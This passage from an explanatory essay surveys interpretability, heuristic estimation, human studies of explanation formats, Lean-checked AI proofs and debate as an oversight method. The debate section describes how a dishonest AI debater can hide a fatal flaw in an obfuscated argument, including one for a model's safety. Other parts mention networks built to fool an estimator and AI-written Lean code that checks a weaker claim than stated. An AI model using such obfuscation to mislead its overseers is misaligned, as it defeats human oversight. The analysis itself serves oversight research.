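### Does a short explanation have to exist?

An empty bound may mean that researchers haven't found the right explanation, or that no short one exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the predicted 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain neural networks, formulated a precise version of this principle in 2023 and describes it in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

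The Center's version is about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit that turns 3n bits into another 3n bits, the surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

There are 2^(2n) such inputs, because the other 2n bits can take any values. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each such input has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n of them to do so. The probability that none does is roughly e^(−2^n). With n = 10, we would expect 1,024 of the 1,048,576 inputs to produce such an output, and the probability that none does is less than 1 in 10^444.

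Some circuits do have the property, but for a clear reason. A circuit that reverses every bit, for example, turns the final zeros into ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, and that a program can check it. It states that there is a verification program that runs in polynomial time, reads a circuit and a certificate, and meets two conditions:

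- For every circuit with the property, the program accepts some certificate whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, the program accepts no certificate.

The Center first considered ordinary circuits that always output 1. This version was too easy, because a program could try a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any explanation. Many random circuits also give the same output for every input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. Reversible circuits avoid this second problem, and a few random inputs are very unlikely to reveal a rare exception.

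#### Why the conjecture asks for only 99%

The conjecture allows the program to make some mistakes. If the program had to reject every certificate for every circuit that lacks the property, any accepted certificate would be a proof, and every circuit with the property would have a short proof. This would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

The reason is that the property can encode the very hard question of whether a model refuses every application. We can turn any yes-or-no model with n inputs, such as the lender's, into a reversible circuit that reads an application, n spare bits and n final bits. The circuit flips all the final bits if the model refuses the application and leaves them unchanged if the model approves it. When the final bits start as zeros, they stay zeros only for an approved application, so the circuit has the property if and only if the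 model refuses every application. If every such circuit with the property had a short proof of it, then every model that refuses all applications would have a short proof that it does, which is equivalent to NP = coNP.

The Center also gives an example of a circuit that the program would probably accept by mistake. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. For any setting of the first n bits, we would expect one success among the 2^n eligible inputs, so about 37% of such circuits have the property. The program must accept all of these, and because the unchanged bits are the only structure it can use, it would also accept the other 63%. A certificate is therefore evidence that the property is plausible, but not a proof.

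#### Making the conjecture stronger

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. In the stronger version, the program's error rate on circuits that lack the property can be as small as we like, but not zero.

The method converts the question "is this circuit one of the program's mistakes?" into another reversible circuit, which has the property whenever the answer is no. The new program requires certificates for both circuits. Every circuit that has the property still passes, and the extra assumption guarantees that a fixed share δ of the mistakes fails the check on the second circuit. After m rounds, the share of mistakes is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

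If δ is 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to reduce the mistakes to one in a million. Each round can also make verification much slower. If the conversion takes time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, the exponent in the running-time bound doubles every round, growing by a factor of about 3 × 10^26 over 88 rounds. The program would still run in polynomial time, but it would be too slow to use.

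#### Doubts about the conjecture

No one has proved or disproved the conjecture. The researcher who proved the amplification result is inclined to think it is false, but points out that a disproof would be hard to find because it would also prove that P and NP are different. The Alignment Research Center believes the conjecture but suspects that standard mathematics can't prove it, since some circuit might have the property purely by chance.

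The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. A certificate doesn't have to describe the circuit's structure, so a clever program might meet both conditions without explaining anything. The Center says it would revise the conjecture if someone found such a program.

Even if true, the conjecture wouldn't guarantee an explanation that people can read. A polynomial can be very large, and even the Center's more optimistic guess is that a certificate need be only slightly longer than the circuit. For a 10-terabyte network, the certificate could again be about 10 terabytes. The Center accepts this because it wants explanations that computers can use, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures.

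The conjecture also doesn't directly cover trained networks. The Center reasons that a trained network's low error would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network, so it should have an explanation too. Not all researchers share this intuition. The Center says it hasn't worked directly on the conjecture for some time, although its confidence in its wider research still partly depends on the conjecture.

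### Estimates in place of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid compounding errors by giving up worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center's alternative is a heuristic argument, which assumes quantities are independent unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose 10% of the lender's applicants have missed a payment and 10% have no salary. From these figures alone, a proof can establish only that between 0% and 10% have both problems. A heuristic argument treats the two as independent and multiplies them to get an estimate of 1%. The estimate goes up if we learn that people without a salary miss more payments. The calculation for reversible circuits made the same kind of assumption when it treated each input's chance of success as independent.

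A heuristic argument doesn't have to assume that 100 small errors all push the result in the same direction, so it can give a useful estimate where a proof gives a bound too loose to be useful. But the estimate can be wrong, so an inspector can't treat it as a guarantee.

In 2025, researchers at the Center conjectured that an estimate based on a network's internal workings can always match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour, including testing it on random inputs. The estimator may need a record of how the network was trained. If the conjecture is true, researchers should be able to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

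*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the first substantial evidence for this idea. It presents a way to estimate each output's average over random inputs for MLPs with random weights. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. The new method instead starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it.

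The calculation tracks "cumulants", numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, second-order cumulants describe how much the neurons vary and how they vary together, and higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. The method ignores cumulants above a chosen order, which amounts to assuming that the neurons have no more complicated relationships.

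The independence assumption works for different neurons, whose relationships weaken as the network gets wider. It fails when the same neuron appears twice in a calculation, because a quantity is never independent of itself. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues add separate corrections for these cases. When they removed the corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider.

For networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each, they prove that their best method can reach a given small error about n times faster than random testing. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions. Experiments used 256 neurons per layer and a more common activation function. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than random testing, and with four they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than random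 testing.

The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Random testing with that many runs would almost always miss such an event.

This would help the lender's inspector, who had almost no chance of finding one wrongly approved application among 1.1 trillion by random testing. But the guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, and the lender's model is trained. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the standard method, possibly because the weights were no longer random.

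Some researchers propose separating the structure that training created in a network from the remaining randomness. They expect this to require a record of the training process. For networks designed to deceive the estimator, they expect to need a record of how the weights were chosen. An inspector who receives only the finished model would have neither record.

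## How long an explanation can people check, and does the format matter?

Researchers have not found a general limit on the length of explanation that people can check. In experiments, longer explanations take more time, but new concepts and harder questions slow people down more than a few extra lines do. Changing the format sometimes helps and sometimes makes no difference. The formats that people like or trust do not reliably help them find mistakes.

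The experiments measure simulation, error detection, trust and preference, and a person can score high on one and low on another. In a simulation task, the person uses an explanation to predict the model's output. In an error-detection task, they have to notice when an output or a step in an explanation is wrong. Trust means accepting an output as correct, and preference means liking one explanation more than another.

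### New concepts slow readers more than extra lines

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues tested rule sets of up to ten lines. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. They wrote the rules about invented aliens so that participants wouldn't rely on what they already knew. Some rules stated which foods an alien would like, and others, with the same logical structure, stated which drugs would treat its symptoms. In an example from their longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

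For simulation questions, participants chose a food or drug that fitted the rules. For verification questions, they judged whether a suggested food or drug fitted. For counterfactual questions, they judged whether the answer would change if one fact changed, such as "calm" becoming "grumpy". An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), used only verification questions.

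Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines, the number of items in each rule's output, and how often the rules repeated the relevant facts. They also varied the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules use more than once. For example, if several of the lender's rules use the combination "has a salary or a guarantor, and has a clean payment record", the lender could write it out each time or define it once as "secure" and then use that name.

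The table gives the estimated extra time that people needed for a correct answer.

| Change | Drug rules | Food rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

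Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's text describes the effects of length as statistically significant only for the food rules, but its p-values are significant only for the drug rules.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a question difficult spent longer on it. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 participants. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules, and longer explanations may cause more mistakes among everyone else.

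#### When a name shortens the text

Named concepts made people slower, although Lage and colleagues had expected them to save time by shortening the rules. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. A reader who sees "secure" in a rule has to find its definition, work out whether it applies, and then return to the rule.

In the experiment, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved little text. Naming can save much more when a concept appears often. If a concept has five conditions and appears in 20 rules, writing it out each time takes 100 conditions, while defining it once takes five conditions and 20 uses of the name. Readers might also remember the definition after a few uses. Lage and colleagues call for tests with more frequent and more familiar concepts.

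Each intermediate result that a circuit or program reuses can be a new concept for the reader. The number of distinct concepts probably matters more than how often each is used. For example, the circuit for the parity of 20 inputs repeats one idea, "odd so far", 19 times, while a reader has to learn 20 ideas to understand a list of 20 unrelated features from a language model.

#### Following a rule without making a mistake

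Complexity can reduce accuracy when time is short. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) uses a task from a 2020 study by Oprea, in which people follow a rule that is formally a finite automaton. The rule specifies which letter to type first and which to type in response to each random letter after that. Participants earn the higher payment only if they type all 20 letters correctly within 60 seconds. Mistake rates were higher for more complex rules, both in Oprea's experiment and in pilot sessions for the 2026 study.

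Following a rule also gets riskier as the trace gets longer, even when the rule is no longer. If someone has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, they have an 82% chance of completing 20 steps correctly but only a 13% chance of completing 200.

### Some questions take longer than others

In Lage and colleagues' experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they answered the counterfactual ones less accurately. This matters to the lender's inspector, because "would the decision change if the postcode changed?" is a counterfactual question.

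*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found a similar difference when people tried to understand a system that makes recommendations to groups. The table gives the average number of seconds per question.

| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 113.2 | 36.8 |
| Text | 58.5 | 114.3 | 39.0 |
| Graph | 48.4 | 111.6 | 39.5 |

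The choice of explanation changed the average response time by about ten seconds at most, while counterfactual questions took almost a minute or more longer than either of the other two types. Counterfactual questions required people to simulate the system several times in a row. Error-detection questions were quick partly because they had only two possible answers.

A person who can predict an AI system's decisions may still be wrong about how it makes them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of an AI system's decisions. When asked for the system's rule, 12 stated it correctly, nine gave a wrong one, and two reported no pattern.

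How much of an explanation a person has to read also depends on the question. Someone who wants a tree's decision for one case needs to read only one path. *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, drawing on a 98-question survey of 69 people, proposes measures based on leaf depth and branching. These measures suit questions about one case better than questions that require comparing every path.

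### The same rules in different formats

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) tested inexperienced users on credit-scoring models. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables, which arrange conditions and outcomes in a grid, than with decision trees or lists of rules. They also preferred the tables.

Other comparisons have found that different formats work best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reviews a study in which trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies, and another in which indented if-then-else text worked better than both for finding the conditions that led to a particular action. People have also been faster and more accurate with independent rules than with decision lists, where the order of the rules matters.

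Yuan and colleagues ran their own experiment on layout, using the same rules throughout. Ordinary text puts an input wherever it happens to fall in a sentence. An aligned layout gives each input its own column, as in these three rules for the lender:

| Salary | Payment record | Guarantor | Deposit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clean | | | Approve |
| | | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| | Missed payment | | No | Refuse |

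When rules are aligned in columns, a reader can see how they use deposits by looking down one column instead of searching every line. Alignment greatly reduced the time people needed, and replacing text with graphical symbols reduced it by a smaller amount. Neither change made people less accurate. Aligned rules look much like a decision table, so layout may explain part of the advantage of tables in the credit-scoring experiment.

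#### Reading temporal logic

No format solved the problem in an experiment reported in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). The experiment tested signal temporal logic, which can state, for example, that a robot must always avoid certain squares and must reach a goal before a deadline. The 62 participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a set of constraints on the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet the constraints.

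Each participant judged 30 cases. The constraints appeared as a formula, as a decision tree, or as English text with one condition per line and nested parts indented. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the 60 possible cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Format had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English text, and several said that seeing what the symbols meant helped, but they were no better at judging it. Siu and colleagues also found no significant effect of length or nesting, although the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols. There was a slight trend towards more mistakes on the more complex formulas.

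People did worst when the constraints allowed the blue team to lose, answering these cases wrongly more often than correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That plan shows only that blue can win, and participants needed to find just one losing plan to see that blue could also lose. An inspector could make the same mistake by finding a few applications that the lender treats fairly and concluding that it treats all of them fairly.

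Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the thirteen who rated themselves as familiar were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the formulas into English therefore didn't remove the main difficulty, which was considering every plan the constraints allowed.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which studied students and researchers who already knew a related logic. These readers had the easier task of judging whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better overall, but again had more trouble recognising violations. Some also misread "until", or ignored or added "always".

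Claims that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret have rarely been tested with human participants. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and no one other than a paper's own authors had been asked to interpret its specifications.

### Finding errors in a language model's reasoning

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of showing the same solutions to school mathematics problems. The analysis covered 125 university students. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps and had to identify any faulty step. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error.

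| Format | Correctly judged the solution | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, so the second is more informative. All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures. The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between the interactive formats, and none of the pairwise differences in time was significant. It also reports the same overall test statistic for judging solutions, for finding faulty steps and for time, which is probably a copying error.

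Besides changing the format, the interactive versions included a summary of the problem, gave each variable a colour and let students move through the steps at their own pace. Any of these features could have helped, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph is better than text with the same features.

Students in Zhou and colleagues' study rated the graph highest for satisfaction and found the pseudo-code most engaging, but the interactive text was the format they most wanted to use for studying mathematics.

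#### Explanations that persuade

University students can work out a school mathematics problem without the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that participants would struggle to solve themselves. They gave high-school graduates each problem with an AI system's answer, and half of the answers were right. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

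| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper reports the first and last columns. The middle one follows from them because half of the answers were right.

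People were equally accurate overall with the full reasoning and the two-sided arguments. The full reasoning mainly helped them accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. The summary helped less than the full reasoning, which is some evidence against always choosing a shorter version.

These differences are small for groups of this size. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 53% and 47% is about six judgements. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful formats for understanding how the model reached its answer, although the full reasoning was among the best formats for accuracy.

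*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a clearer downside to explanations. When the model gave no sources, adding an explanation raised people's accuracy to 78.2% on questions the model got right but lowered it to 17.2% on questions the model got wrong. Explanations made answers more convincing to people whether or not the answers were true.

What people trust can also depend on the subject. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants chose which of two responses they found more trustworthy, and their choices did not always match the responses' quality. Naming sources increased trust most on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources on subjective ones.

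### When showing the model hides its mistakes

Even a very short and accurate description of a model can make its mistakes harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model added up a fixed amount for each feature. One version used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and another used eight. Within each group, some people saw the amounts and others saw only the predictions.

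For all but one unusual apartment, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any differences between the groups on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the amounts for two features predicted the model's output best, while those who saw the amounts for all eight did worst, even worse than people who saw no amounts. So showing how the model worked helped people predict its output only when there was little to read.

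Simulating the model more accurately didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model in full followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because its predictions were more accurate on average than their own. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature model, but this didn't affect how closely they followed it.

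The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the amounts the model added corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same effect appeared in a second experiment with lower prices.

One possible reason is that people who were busy reading the numbers didn't notice the strange apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the amounts corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the amounts, so a short note about what to look for helped more than a complete account of the calculation.

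More detail can help with other tasks. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system were important for understanding it accurately. They also cite Bussone and colleagues, who found that very detailed explanations of medical decision tools increased trust but made people rely on the tools too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. An auditor who chose the length by asking users which version they trusted could therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

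### From short experiments to real audits

Lage and colleagues tested no more than ten lines, with questions about one alien at a time, so their results do not establish a page limit. At the rates they measured, a page of 50 rules would add only about a minute, but they give no reason to expect the same rate over a full page, or over the 352,716 rules for "at least 11 of 21 conditions".

Questions about every possible case may also be much harder than questions about a single case. In most of these experiments, people judged a single prediction, answer or solution. Siu and colleagues asked whether a set of constraints would always work, which is closer to an inspector's question about postcode. Their participants had the most trouble when the answer was no.

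Professional auditors would have more training and time than most of these participants, and they could use software to search for counterexamples. Experience seems to help. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research on computer scientists who had studied Z, a formal specification language. Years of experience were a better predictor of how accurately they interpreted specifications than the type of training was, although even these experts sometimes relied on everyday habits of reasoning instead of logic.

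None of these experiments tested experts who had hours to examine a trained network's circuit. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from their own experience with the method, that it takes one to two hours to understand an attribution graph. To test whether that time is enough, researchers could plant known errors in such graphs and count how many the experts find.

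## How can a person rely on an explanation too long to read?

A person can rely on a long explanation without reading it all if something else can find its mistakes. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so the person only has to read the statement and its assumptions, but this works only for claims that someone can state formally. In a debate, a second AI system looks for mistakes, and the person judges only the step on which the two systems disagree. This works only if the second system can find the mistakes.

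### A 13-million-line proof of a one-line statement

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually check these proofs because they have so many steps. Lean, like Coq, is a language for such proofs.

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, or 260,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. It is so long partly because Lean requires every step to be written out, including those a human author would skip as obvious, and partly because most of the published work behind the theorem had never been formalised.

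The theorem itself fits on one line of Lean:

`∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader who understands this line and trusts the checker doesn't need to read any of the 29,511 theorems in the proof.

The reader needs to know what the proof assumes. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so someone could "prove" the theorem in one line by adding it as an axiom. According to a technical report from Anthropic, the proof uses three axioms, all standard, and two independent external checkers also verified it.

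The second check matters because Lean can have bugs. The presentation *Lean* explains that users need to trust only Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, and that several independent kernels exist. But Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false statement. If different people wrote the checkers, a false proof is unlikely to get past every one used.

Most statements need more than one line. Problems for Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation are meant to be hard and to use mostly existing definitions, with perhaps "a page or so" of extra setup. The existing definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of more than 2.2 million lines. As with a dictionary of features, a short statement can therefore depend on definitions that nobody counts in its length.

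### When Lean checks a different claim

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers should run several tests before they rely on AI-written Lean code, and that in many cases nobody has run them systematically for OpenAI's papers. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's finding that around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the conjecture.

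Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system succeeds at formalising a proof if Lean accepts the result, so it can change the argument. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the written argument is correct.

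Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical English, and that this problem is even harder than deciding whether a program halts. This is a worst-case result, and many statements are easy for a person to check. A Lean certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, therefore advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, even if AI writes the proofs.

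A small mistake can make a statement worthless. Suppose the lender wants to prove that postcode never matters. The statement should say that any two applications that agree on every field except postcode get the same decision. Without "except postcode", it covers only pairs of identical applications. It is then true of every model, so Lean would accept a proof of it even for a model that refuses people because of their postcode.

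A proof can be checked without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work.

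A proof that the lender's inspector doesn't understand may be enough to approve one version of the model, but it applies only to that version's weights. If the lender retrains the model, an inspector who doesn't know why the old proof worked has little basis for predicting whether the claim still holds.

### Why "the model is safe" is hard to state

The postcode claim can be stated clearly in formal terms, and so could the earlier claims about small transformers, where the right answer was the largest of four numbers. No formal statement of "the model is safe" is as widely accepted.

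Even one part of safety is hard to define. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a language model never gives useful help with building a weapon. To state this formally, the developer needs a rule that decides whether each text the model could write would help. The answer depends on what the reader already knows, what materials they can get, and what the model wrote for them earlier. Two experts could write different rules, and the model might satisfy one and break the other. Lean could check a proof about either rule, but it couldn't determine which rule matches what people mean by "safe".

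A formal rule could also be too long for people to check easily. If the rule used a second neural network to recognise dangerous text, the proof would show only that the first network never produces text that the second classifies as dangerous.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for questions that people can't easily define in advance but can judge with help. Two AI systems give competing answers and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning.

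"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person follows this single line of argument until they can judge the last statement, without reading a full comparison of the two places, which could be enormous. If both systems choose their best arguments, the outcome is evidence about the arguments they left out.

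Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. In a first experiment, two programs debated which digit an image showed, and the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

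### How many bits must the judge read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by "debate query complexity". This is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, from the input and the debate, for the honest side to be able to win whatever the other side writes. They prove that if a function has a circuit with s gates, each with two inputs, its debate query complexity is at most

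log₂(s) + 3

with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose Alice says the circuit's output for one application is 0, and Bob says it is 1. Their debate has three steps.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the output gate, he can name that gate instead, because she has contradicted her own claim.
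3. The judge reads the number of the gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, then the gate's value and the values of its two inputs, which take three more. Bob wins if he was right about the gate, and otherwise Alice wins.

If the output is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate, and Bob has no mistake to show the judge. If the output is 1, Alice must either write 1 for the output gate or write a wrong value for some gate. Bob can work through the circuit from the inputs to find the first gate with a wrong value. The values of that gate's inputs are correct, so the judge can see that the gate's value doesn't follow from them.

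The earlier circuit for the parity of 20 inputs has 57 gates. Suppose the number of true inputs is odd, but Alice claims it is even and makes her mistake at gate 24, an "and" gate. She has written 1 for both of its inputs but 0 for its output. Bob names gate 24, and the judge reads that number in six bits, then Alice's values for the gate's output and two inputs in three more. Since "1 and 1" is 1, Bob wins, and the judge has read nine bits.

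The rule set for the same function has 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each. As a circuit, it needs 10,485,759 gates to join all the conditions.

| Description of parity | Gates Alice must fill in | Bits to name a gate | Total bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 57 | 6 | 9 |
| Rule set | 10,485,759 | 24 | 27 |

The rule set is about 184,000 times longer than the circuit, but the judge reads only three times as many bits. In general, the logarithm turns an exponential gap in length into a much smaller gap for the judge, while the debaters still face the full gap. Alice can fill in ten million gates almost instantly. The rule set for the parity of 300 inputs has 2^299 rules, so no computer could write out her side of a debate about it, even though the judge would need to read only 311 bits.

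Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a bound based on a circuit's depth, the largest number of gates between an input and the output. For the rule set, this bound leads to a debate that people might find more natural. Alice claims that the application matches no rule. Bob uses 19 bits to name a rule that he says it matches, and Alice uses five to name a condition in that rule that she says the application fails. The judge then reads one field of the application, which brings the total to 25 bits.

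A judge must read at least five bits to decide a debate about the parity of 20 inputs. Each bit the judge reads can affect which one they read next, so a judge who reads four bits has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 places to look. At least five of the 20 inputs would then never affect the verdict, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

The paper proves that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem that debate can solve efficiently. In its example, an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries. That is close to the minimum for a function that depends on every bit, and harder functions can need more. If the circuit has a million cubed gates, for example, the general bound is 63 bits, which a person could read in about a minute.

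#### What the count leaves out

The judge also has to know that gate 24 is an AND gate and which gates feed into it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone knows the circuit, so they don't count the work of looking this up. In practice, the judge needs a trustworthy copy of the circuit and software to find the right entry.

This kind of debate also settles only one input at a time. To challenge the global claim that postcode never matters, Bob first has to find two applications that differ only in postcode and get different decisions. Two short debates can then establish what the model does with each. If the model's circuit has a million gates, each debate takes at most 23 bits. But the pair may be extremely hard to find. If the model makes one exception among a trillion applications, Bob could lose because he never found it, and the judge would accept a false claim.

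### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob can find a faulty gate because Alice has written down every value, and checking them takes him about as long as running the circuit. For a larger problem, the full argument may be too long to write. Alice can instead split her claim into smaller claims, Bob can choose one to challenge, and they can repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. But Bob then has to know which smaller claim is false before anyone has worked out the details.

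In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often gain an advantage by making an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example about prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, but Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no publicly known fast method of finding them. If Bob picks a range at random,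 he will probably pick one where Alice's claim is true. Even if he picks one where it is false, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

The same could happen with a safety argument. Suppose Alice supports "this model will not deceive its users" with a thousand smaller claims. Bob has good reason to doubt the conclusion but can't tell which smaller claim is wrong. If he can challenge only one, he will probably choose a true claim and lose.

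#### Writing out the whole argument

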